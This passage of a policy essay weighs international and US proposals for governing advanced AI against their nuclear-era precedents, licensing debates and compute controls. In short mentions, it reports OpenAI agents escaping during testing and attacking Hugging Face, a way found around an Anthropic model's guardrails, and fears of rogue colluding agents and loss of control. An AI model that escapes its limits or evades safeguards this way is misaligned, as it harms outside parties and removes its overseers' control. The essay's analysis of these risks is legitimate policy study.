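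The federalists' problem was war, and the bomb made war worse. So they had a better claim to consistency than the mass transit advocates, who kept proposing subsidies but changed the problem the subsidies were meant to solve. But the federalists' plan depended on only one fact about the bomb, its destructiveness. If physicists had found that a country could make a bomb from clay, Lilienthal's group would have had to start again, since no agency can own all the clay in the world. Reves could have published the same book, with a stronger argument for it.

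After Hiroshima, plans for international control of atomic energy overlapped with plans for world government. Oppenheimer told newspaper readers in 1946 that the official plan proposed that "in the field of atomic energy there be set up a world government". Albert Einstein, who had always opposed nationalism, became an adviser to the United World Federalists, which had 47,000 members at its peak in 1949. In a thesis on the American atomic scientists, Qifeng He argues that their plans for world government grew from differing ideas about scientific freedom, internationalism and social responsibility, as well as from fear of nuclear war. A scientist's support for world government after 1945 could therefore have come from the bomb, from an older conviction, or from both.

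National and business interests are easier to see in the next version of the American plan. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present it to the UN. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), delivered on 14 June, kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, whom no great power could protect with its veto. Zaidi and Dafoe identify two further changes. Private industry would do the mining and refining, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up much in return.

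Baruch derived the rule on vetoes from the threat. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless anyway, because if the agreement broke down the only real sanction would be war. The change to mining is harder to justify. With companies mining legally, inspectors would again have to find out where the ore went, a difficulty that ownership was meant to remove. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may have wanted to protect private business, to reduce the risk to the United States if the plan failed, and to avoid looking like a "messenger boy" for Lilienthal's group.

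Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying them all within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. Each government's plan began with the step that would disadvantage the other more. The negotiations had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### An atomic agency for AI

In 1957 governments settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post about superintelligent AI, describes the agency as much weaker than that plan. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons, but it doesn't own the industry. Much of this work is required by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

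AI companies took this weaker body as a model. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* predicted a need for "something like an IAEA" to oversee the development of AI far more capable than people. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models. The statement also described two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could create a joint project that absorbed existing ones, or developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year.

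OpenAI returned to the subject repeatedly in late 2026:

- In September it asked the United States to lead global standards for frontier and self-improving AI, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described the plan as a coalition.
- The same month, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.
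- In October he described three possible futures to his staff, as first reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A Chinese account of the meeting, Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), lists them as a body like the IAEA, a merger of the main AI laboratories, and one company getting far enough ahead to stop the rest. Altman preferred the first and opposed the last.
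- At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

OpenAI's 2023 statement already included a joint project, agreed limits and an agency for AI like the one for atomic energy. Over the next three years the evidence about AI's dangers changed a great deal, while OpenAI's list of international remedies barely changed, as the solution-first account predicts. But the statement was about a future technology, so OpenAI may have anticipated the danger correctly and had no reason to revise the list.

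The clearest change is that an American-led coalition would lead instead of an international authority. This change is hard to connect with any new fact about the danger and easier to connect with the need for support in Washington, although a coalition might also be quicker to set up than a global agency. It is less clear what OpenAI would give up in the meantime. Stanciuc reported that Altman told the Security Council the company would slow down. But according to Huxiu, he told staff the following month that it could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree.

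Academics and campaigners have also produced plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews risks from cyberattacks to loss of human control and recommends a conditional treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a treaty that would restrict computing power, with ways to locate and monitor existing AI chips. The campaign group ControlAI concludes from Baruch's failure, in *Cold War to Code War*, that an AI agreement should make it politically easier for countries to give up authority. That may be good advice for getting a treaty signed, but it doesn't address how AI would cause harm or whether the treaty would prevent it.

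### Whether AI has a uranium

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, observe that people already justify models for governing AI by comparing it to older technologies. They examine nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The choice of comparison matters because someone who likens AI to encryption, software that anyone can copy, will expect much less from inspectors than someone who likens it to plutonium.

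We can test the nuclear comparison by taking the facts that the 1946 plan relied on and looking for their counterparts in AI.

| What the plan relied on | Atomic energy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| An input that nobody can do without | Uranium, with rich deposits in few places | Advanced chips, which few companies can make |
| A stable minimum quantity | Physics largely sets how much a bomb needs | Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability |
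| Theft that shows up in the accounts | Some material is missing | A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place |
| A line between safe and dangerous work | The steps towards a bomb define it | The same model may repair software or attack it |
| Governments in charge of development | States paid for and controlled it | Private companies do most of it |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and in one respect they are easier to control, because a country can't dig them up. If the danger is that a developer loses control of a very large new system, inspectors could look for the large data centres needed to build it. Counting chips helps far less against criminals misusing a model that someone has already trained and copied, since running a model takes much less hardware than training it.

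Even where the chips can be found, the IAEA's main task doesn't quite match the threat. Its inspectors check whether a country has diverted material from a permitted use to a forbidden one. A company could lose control of an AI system while using its chips for exactly the purpose it had declared, so inspectors would need a way to tell whether the system itself was safe. OpenAI's proposal adds tests against safety standards to the nuclear model, but these tests depend on measurements that researchers don't yet have for loss of control.

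Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb does, while the risk of an AI accident is subtler and depends more on theory. Countries also gain less from extra nuclear weapons once they can reliably retaliate after an attack, but nobody has identified a similar point for more capable AI. Countries would therefore give up more by agreeing to cap AI capability than by agreeing to cap nuclear weapons.

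The 1946 report raises a harder problem for proposals to create an IAEA for AI, because Lilienthal's group considered having inspectors watch over competing owners of a dangerous technology and unanimously rejected the idea. Their reasons seem to apply at least as well to AI, where the companies are rivals, the technology changes quickly, and the people who understand it best mostly work for the companies the agency would inspect. Anyone who derived the proposal from the dangers of AI should be able to explain why inspection would work better this time.

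They could answer that the consultants were too pessimistic. Quartz calls the IAEA's record in controlling the spread of nuclear technology mixed, but far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could build them. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, and exempts the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an agency that copied these rules would exempt the countries closest to superintelligence. OpenAI's agency would have to inspect those countries, so despite its name it would need some of the powers that governments failed to agree on in 1946.

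*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reaches a similar difficulty from the other direction. It considers non-proliferation as a possible foundation for governing AI, but warns that this approach may work less well than it did for nuclear weapons. Verified limits on development would cover more of the risks, but verification may pose problems that no technology can solve. The paper also finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It then considers an international monopoly, which is much closer to what Lilienthal's group proposed.

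### A CERN for AI

Some people now use "CERN for AI" to mean a monopoly of this kind, but the phrase originally had a different purpose. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. In 2018 a network of European AI researchers called CLAIRE began campaigning for a comparable centre for AI. Its members worried about losing talent and business to the United States and China, and wanted more public investment. CERN is a sensible model for that problem, since it pools money, attracts scientists and publishes its results.

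European officials still use the comparison in this sense. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres and likened the project to CERN. She wanted scientists and smaller companies to be able to develop the most advanced models, as well as the biggest firms. This would probably increase the number of organisations developing such models.

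The safety versions are meant to reduce it. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The joint government project that OpenAI suggested that year would also have absorbed existing efforts. In 2026 Altman described a merger of the main laboratories to his staff. He called it the "Demis plan", after Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who has spoken in favour of a CERN for advanced AI.

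The proposal for a monopoly follows fairly directly from one account of the danger, in which competing developers neglect safety because they fear falling behind. Merging them would remove the competition, but this would work only if nobody else could build the same systems and the joint laboratory kept its most dangerous results secret. CERN has never tried to stop other laboratories from doing particle physics, and it exists largely to share what it finds. The safety proposals therefore keep CERN's pooled funding and staff but reverse its openness and add a ban on competitors. Lilienthal's Atomic Development Authority would have been a more accurate comparison, though perhaps a less attractive one because governments never created it.

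This history doesn't fit the solution-first account very well. The European researchers wanted a well-funded laboratory and attached it to the problem of competitiveness. The later authors borrowed the name, but they had to design an institution with almost opposite rules to address a different threat. The solution-first account is more plausible for von der Leyen's version, since European researchers had already been asking for shared computing centres.

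### World government again

World federalism never disappeared, and the United World Federalists still exist as Citizens for Global Solutions. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that scholars were again discussing a world state, now as an answer to climate change, terrorism and humanitarian crises as well as nuclear war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) adds poverty and inequality to the problems that supporters hope to solve.

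AI joined the list later. The Common Dreams essay, written in 2023 when a film about Oppenheimer was in cinemas, asks whether a world republic could help humanity deal with climate change, "runaway artificial intelligence" and weapons not yet invented. Most of it is about the 1940s, and it doesn't explain how AI would get out of control or what the republic would do about it. Of the international proposals, this is the closest match to a standing solution, since removing AI from the essay wouldn't affect its argument.

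A more careful federalist could reply that all these problems have the same structure. Every country would benefit if somebody solved them, but each would rather leave the burden to others, so only an authority above them all can make everyone contribute. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work the 2008 essay discusses, argues that smaller political units have merged when new weapons made fighting between them suicidal. If that is right, federalists keep proposing the same remedy because they keep encountering the same problem. Competition between AI developers also fits this pattern, as Altman's remark about OpenAI's competitive position shows.

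But this reasoning justifies only as much authority as the problem requires. Immanuel Kant feared that a world state could become a tyranny with no outside power to remove it and nowhere for its opponents to flee. Someone who takes that danger seriously would want the least powerful body that could stop developers from racing each other. A world government could do that, but so could an agency with authority over only the largest AI projects, which is roughly what Oppenheimer wanted for uranium.

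## Licensing of AI developers

International control needs a treaty, but a government can license AI developers by passing a law. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, cites an English law of 1552 as an early example of licensing. It required alehouses to have licences because of the "abuses and disorders" in them. An AI agency could similarly refuse to license developers whose models were dangerous, but it could also protect existing developers by refusing competitors with safe models.

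The best-known request for AI licences came from OpenAI's Sam Altman in 2023. He had called for regulation before he had an AI company, and he later argued against requiring approval. His view of the danger and his company's circumstances didn't always change together, so his record is useful for testing which of them his proposals followed.

### Altman's positions since 2015

Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 2* in March 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. He asked all governments to regulate the development of AI more intelligent than people. He was concerned that people might misuse AI, for instance to disrupt financial markets or air traffic control, or that someone might build a superhuman system that acted unpredictably. He wanted a new agency to look for groups training such systems, and he wanted companies to show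 regulators regularly what their systems could do. He also suggested that beyond a certain point developers should work only on computers cut off from any network, and that a person should approve each round of self-improvement, though he doubted that these precautions would stop anything except accidental errors.

Altman didn't mention licences, but he connected his proposed rules to particular dangers. He also wrote that technology was often over-regulated, so he wasn't extending a remedy he favoured elsewhere. This is fairly good evidence that his proposal followed from the problem, although he co-founded OpenAI nine months later and may already have had something like it in mind.

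In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted the government to set up an agency to license the most capable AI projects, with the power to revoke a licence. His written statement was weaker. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability. With registration alone, the government would know who was building a powerful model, but might not be able to stop them. Altman described OpenAI's products and safety practices at length, but didn't explain how an unlicensed model might cause a disaster, or why a licence would prevent it better than liability would.

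Two years later he took nearly the opposite position. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, he told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that proposals to make developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, though in 2023 he had called such testing vital. He also doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set AI standards, but thought it could help. His prepared statement had a short passage on safety and a much longer one on the need for chips, energy and data centres.

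In June 2026 OpenAI moved part of the way back, proposing compulsory evaluation without a power to block releases. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman urged lawmakers that week to reject pre-release approvals and instead pay for testing by the Commerce Department. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be the evaluator. It has a budget of $15 million and needs $84 million a year to carry out President Trump's AI plan, according to an estimate in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Under OpenAI's blueprint a late evaluation wouldn't delay a release, so giving CAISI less money would weaken the restraint on developers.

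The Trump administration had begun reviewing models case by case. In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely after negotiating with the government. Altman, who had said 14 months earlier that compulsory vetting would be disastrous, called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. The vetting was legally voluntary, though Axios described the pressure on companies to cooperate as significant.

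His later statements went further:

- In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Altman said the industry might have to slow down, according to an opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman got caught trespassing. His defense? ‘Please give me a monopoly’* (2026).
- In September Lehane asked for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The company now wrote a "safety case", an argument that a system is acceptably safe, before any training run likely to increase capabilities significantly, as Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported.
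- The same week OpenAI supported the independent audits in a House bill, the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this its first support for a federal requirement of that kind, though the June blueprint had already asked for annual audits.
- At the end of November Altman and Greg Brockman made their call for agreed limits on AI's intelligence.

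None of these statements repeated the 2023 request for licences. Comparing what Altman believed, what his company was doing and who governed at each date might help explain the changes.

| Date | View of the danger | OpenAI's business | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Superhuman AI probably decades away | Not yet founded | Obama administration, which Altman thought had lost the technology industry's trust |
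| May 2023 | More capable models could threaten public safety and national security | ChatGPT six months old, with a new multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft | Biden administration, with senators focused on AI safety |
| May 2025 | Human-level AI expected before Trump leaves office | 500 million weekly ChatGPT users and a $500 billion data centre project | Trump administration, which was removing Biden's AI rules |
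| June 2026 | Early signs of AI speeding up its own development | Competing with Anthropic and its Mythos model | Trump administration, with a new order on voluntary reviews |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra model rated "critical" for its cyber capabilities | Preparing to sell shares to the public | Trump administration, now reviewing models before release |

Altman asked for weaker rules in 2025 than in 2023, and the danger alone can't explain the change. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) recalled that Brockman had told senators in 2016 that human-level AI was between 10 and 100 years away. Altman now expected it within four years. If a nearer danger calls for stronger rules, he should have asked for stronger ones than in 2023.

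The best defence of the change is that Altman had become more worried about China. In 2015 he had argued that a little regulation wouldn't make American companies lose their "huge head start". *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by 2025 he thought the United States was ahead by "not a huge amount of time". Someone who mainly fears that an authoritarian government will get powerful AI first could reasonably drop a rule that slows their own side. But a smaller lead doesn't make an accident with superhuman AI less likely, and Altman didn't explain why the accidents he had worried about in 2015 no longer justified checks before release.

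In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman said that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to establish a basic framework. This may explain why OpenAI developed its own safeguards, but not why he argued against compulsory vetting when senators raised it.

Politics fits the record better. In 2023 Altman proposed licences to senators who were looking for a way to regulate AI. In 2025 the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove barriers to AI, and Altman said Cruz's remarks had inspired him. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint came out in the same week as the order on voluntary reviews. The company still disagreed with the White House about who should do the evaluations. It wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do them, while the administration had put the National Security Agency in charge, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from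 White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out.

The administration had also changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks. Because the danger and the politics changed together in 2026, OpenAI could have been responding to either. In 2015, Altman observed that hardly anyone was discussing what to do about the threat, so he had no political demand to satisfy. His worry about AI probably came from thinking about the danger, but his choice of remedy since then has followed the politics in Washington fairly closely.

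### Anthropic's power to block

Altman thanked several people for reading drafts of his 2015 post, "especially Dario" (Dario Amodei). Eleven years later, Amodei's company, Anthropic, took a different position on blocking. It proposed that developers test their models for the four dangers it listed, publish the results and issue a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review the report, with access to the unedited version and to the developer's most capable models.

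A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer hadn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in use.

The agency could then seek fines, as well as the bans and restrictions that set Anthropic's plan apart from OpenAI's. A ban would last until the developer corrected the problem.

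Strictly speaking, neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's is licensing, because a developer could release a model without asking permission first. OpenAI's plan has the government examine a model before release but doesn't let it block the release. Under Anthropic's plan, the government can block a release, but not every release has to wait for its decision.

Anthropic also offered ways to limit the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for each remedy or preventing it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose an evaluator spends three months on a model and wrongly concludes that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Under the second limit, the agency couldn't stop the release even if its own scientists disagreed, because the evaluator was qualified, had enough time and found no serious risk. An aviation regulator that had to accept an outside inspector's verdict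 would be much weaker than the one Amodei takes as his model.

Anthropic's own experience helps explain these limits. In June 2026 Amazon reported a way around an Anthropic model's safety guardrails, and the administration eventually imposed export controls. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes officials "fumbling toward" ever more drastic ways to control the industry, and Anthropic in particular. A company in that position takes a risk by asking for a legal power to block models, which counts in favour of the problem-first account. But Anthropic could also expect that fixed grounds, equal treatment and a right to go to court would protect it better than improvised controls did.

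The two companies also disagreed about state laws. OpenAI wanted Congress to turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national framework that would replace state rules on the same risks, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Anthropic wanted states to keep their powers unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. In a summary published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan warns of a period when neither set of rules would work, because Congress could cancel state laws at once, while the tests and evaluators that OpenAI's national system relies on would take years to build.

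### Agencies proposed before ChatGPT

Legal scholars and politicians had proposed an agency of this kind well before Altman asked for one. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argued that AI is hard to regulate because developers can work in secret, in many places, with systems whose behaviour they can't fully foresee. He suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems but would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if nobody had been careless. Makers of certified systems would have more limited liability.

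Scherer's design gives companies a reason to seek approval without banning those who don't. It suits harms a company can pay for afterwards, such as a car crash, much better than a catastrophe, because the company might not survive to pay or might owe more than it could ever earn.

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, came closer to licensing. He modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. He argued that the behavior of complex algorithms would become increasingly hard to predict and explain. The agency he proposed could sort algorithms by risk, set standards for them and require approval before companies sold the most dangerous ones.

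Both scholars started from features of the technology and looked for an institution suited to them. They were lawyers borrowing a legal institution, so their expertise probably influenced their proposals. But neither had an AI model to sell, and both wrote years before ChatGPT made AI regulation popular.

The senators' bills look more like standing solutions. In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Senator Michael Bennet introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act. It would have created a federal commission to oversee large online platforms, mainly because of worries about competition, misinformation and harm to users. In May 2023, the month of Altman's testimony, Bennet and Senator Peter Welch reintroduced it. They expanded the definition of platforms to cover AI but changed little about the commission's design.

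In July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed another commission, which would license the largest technology platforms. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would apply licensing directly to advanced AI models. Within 16 months, senators had proposed a regulator for platforms, extended that proposal to AI and proposed licences for AI itself. Kingdon would expect something close to this when a problem suddenly attracts attention and the people with a bill ready move first.

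*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023), published the same summer, argues most completely from the threat to licensing. It identifies three difficulties with the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what its model can do. Safeguards on a released model can fail in ways that are hard to prevent. Models also spread through open release, theft or imitation, so nobody can reliably recall a dangerous one.

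Together these difficulties explain why a government might need to act before release. It can't foresee a model's abilities well enough to write a rule against the dangerous ones, or recall a model once evidence of harm appears. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommended safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and enforcement. They considered licensing as one option for enforcement and acknowledged the risk of regulatory capture.

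Some of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which stood to gain or lose from the proposal. But readers can check the argument without trusting them. The case for acting before release would weaken if developers learned to predict dangerous abilities reliably, or if regulators could shut down copied models. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Altman named no conditions that would weaken his case for licensing.

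### Bootleggers and Baptists

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, the economist Bruce Yandle applied his decades-old theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to Altman's request, which had met with suspicion. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the legal shops were closed. According to Yandle, a regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of supporter, because one gives politicians a moral reason to adopt it and the other makes money from it.

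Yandle thought Altman might be both a "Baptist", who supports regulation on moral grounds, and a "bootlegger", who profits from it. Altman's warnings about the risks of AI made a moral case for licensing, which could also give OpenAI an advantage over later competitors, especially if it helped write the standards. Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too. Yandle compared Altman's proposal to Elizabeth I's control of printing in England, where she gave members of a guild the right to print.

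Wheeler reached a similar conclusion from running the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. The agency originally expected broadcasters to provide a diversity of voices and fair coverage in return for their licences, but the industry gradually got these conditions weakened or removed. Wheeler came to regard licences as a way to enrich companies that already had them. He also doubted that AI licences would work, because people who couldn't get one could use freely available models, much as pirate radio stations broadcast without permission.

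Wheeler was mainly concerned with fraud, discrimination and other harms that ordinary AI systems can cause. Licensing a few large developers would indeed miss most of those harms. Anderljung and colleagues were worried about new abilities that would appear first in the most capable models, which only a few companies build. The two sides agreed on much of how licensing works but wanted it to prevent different harms.

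Wheeler's alternative was a new federal agency to set and enforce standards for all AI. He had co-written a proposal for a Digital Platform Agency in 2020, so he too was recommending something he already favoured. Some of the accusers similarly apply an existing diagnosis to AI. David Pearce, who wrote the Washington Examiner piece, explains Altman's call for a slowdown with public choice theory, which treats both politicians and companies as self-interested. He calls regulatory capture "remarkably easy to spot once you know the signs".

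One way to test the charge is to look for supporters with nothing to gain, such as Scherer and Tutt. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of OpenAI who testified beside Altman in 2023, wanted AI to pass a safety review before wide release, as drugs do. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, most of them academics, said governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems. Their support is hard to explain as a plan to protect OpenAI's profits.

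However, Yandle's theory predicts that such people will exist, since they are the Baptists. Their support shows that someone can want licences without profiting from them, but it is little guide to why a company wants them. How the companies acted when a licence might have helped them is a better test. If OpenAI wanted licences to keep out competitors, it should have wanted them even more in 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users to protect and could easily have afforded the lawyers. Instead, Altman argued against compulsory vetting, and a year later OpenAI argued against giving the government a veto. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge.

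A company that can be refused a licence may prefer rules that cost its competitors money but can't keep its own products off the market. Requirements for evaluations, audits and published reports fit that description well. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) argues that large laboratories already do everything OpenAI wants to require, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply.

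But OpenAI asked Congress to exempt smaller companies. Lehane wanted the requirements to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models. Anthropic's framework has an exemption that is even easier to check. It would cover only developers that use more than a set amount of computing power and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spent $900 million and earned $300 million would be exempt, however dangerous its model. The threshold looks like a compromise between reducing the danger and leaving room for competitors, because neither a company trying to shut out start-ups nor someone who cared only about safety would be likely to choose it.

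The rest of the charge concerns the choice between national and state rules. Brockman personally backs Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI regulation, while OpenAI supports selected state bills in California. The Next Web observes that the two positions are consistent if the concern is which state rules pass. A company operating nationwide would save money by following one set of rules instead of 50. This financial interest has little to do with keeping out competitors. It would explain OpenAI's wish to replace state laws much better than it would explain the company's changing views on licences.

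### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how closely they resemble licensing and in the danger they address.

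Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a true licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) names threats to the economy, national security and human survival, and refers to developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Approval before release could prevent some of these harms, but it would do less about agents that escape during testing, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. Schiff seems aware of this, since he also wants independent monitors inside the companies. He compares AI with social media, which he thinks Congress failed to regulate, so his case for acting quickly rests partly on an older problem.

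The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. These provisions fit the Hugging Face attack closely, because the evaluators could watch systems before release and the developer would have to pay for the damage. Pearce thinks courts can already make OpenAI pay under existing law, so supporters of the draft need to show what a new liability rule would add. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which addresses a different danger, that AI will improve faster than people can learn to control it. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if AI is improving that quickly, much of the growth could happen before anyone had the power to limit it.

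The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft covering much more than safety. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's section on frontier AI as a separate bill on 23 July, with four co-sponsors. Bullock had called the larger draft the best federal proposal yet, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would cancel so many state laws. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place but would set no binding federal safety standards.

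The bill's full title refers to "frontier risk", which covers much more than the escaped agents Schiff describes. Its best-known provision, independent audits, could apply to almost any danger, which may have helped it attract supporters with different worries. One of them is Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he argued that no legislature could write perfect rules for such a fast-moving technology, and recommended "a competitive market of independent verifiers" instead. This is a reasonable answer to the difficulty of writing rules, but it is also what members of an instrument constituency would recommend, since a law requiring audits creates work for auditors.

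The main ideas in all three proposals are older than the events that brought them to Congress's attention. In 2016 Scherer proposed using liability to make developers more careful, and in 2017 Tutt called for approval before release. Even a limit on how fast capabilities grow appeared in OpenAI's 2023 statement on superintelligence. The multiple streams framework predicts this pattern. But the SAFE AI Act appears to select among the old ideas in response to a recent failure, and someone reasoning from that failure alone might well have chosen the same ones.

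## Limits on computing power and the call to halt

The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but officials can't easily measure a capability before someone has built the system. They can count chips, so many people who want to slow or stop dangerous AI development propose limiting computing power, or compute.

### Why chips are easy to regulate

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict an encryption algorithm called RSA. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to control for four reasons:

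- Governments can detect it. The largest AI computing clusters contain tens of thousands of chips and use as much power as tens of thousands of American homes.
- Owners can exclude people from it. Two developers can't use the same computing power at once, and whoever holds a chip can cut off a user.
- Officials can count the chips and measure how fast they work.
- Few companies make them. A single manufacturer produces most of the advanced chips used for AI.

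These properties make it possible for a government to control compute, but they aren't a reason to do so. Sastry and colleagues add that developers have reliably produced more capable models by using more compute. If the danger comes from new abilities in the largest models, compute is one of its causes as well as a convenient place to intervene.

The argument works less well for some other dangers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. Someone who began by asking how such a tool might help create a dangerous pathogen would probably look for a better place to intervene than the chip supply. Sastry and colleagues accept this limit and recommend compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

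Their paper still starts with the tool and describes what governments could do with it, such as track large training runs, give chips to academics, change the overall pace of AI progress or build a joint "megaproject". Some of these uses would speed up AI development and others would slow it down, so they can't all be answers to the same threat. The authors disagreed about which were desirable. Lilienthal's group also took advantage of a convenient fact, that atomic energy depends on uranium, but its single aim was to prevent the building of bombs. Anyone who cites the paper to support a cap on compute needs to supply the threat analysis separately.

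### Export controls and safety research

Governments could restrict chip sales before AI safety researchers took an interest in chips. Export controls let a country stop its companies from selling militarily useful technology to rivals. In October 2022 the United States used them to ban sales to Chinese organisations of advanced chipmaking equipment and the chips most relevant to AI. It updated the rules a year later. The main aim was to slow China's technological progress, especially in military uses.

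The controls were a standing solution, although the problem was close to the one they were designed for. They restrict Chinese buyers, which shows that the government had the threat from China in mind. They let an American company train a model of any size, so they do nothing to stop an American developer from losing control of one.

The researchers' interest in compute is more recent. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) called hardware a "tangible point of control" because companies produce it in fewer places and governments can monitor it more easily than software. Hwang mainly worried about surveillance, unemployment and conflict between countries, and already expected export controls to play a significant role. Hwang also warned that this leverage might not last if researchers learned to train AI with less compute. Six years later Sastry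 and colleagues, several of whom worked for OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, credited Hwang as one of the first to see the importance of compute. They added biological weapons and AI that deliberately causes harm to the list of dangers.

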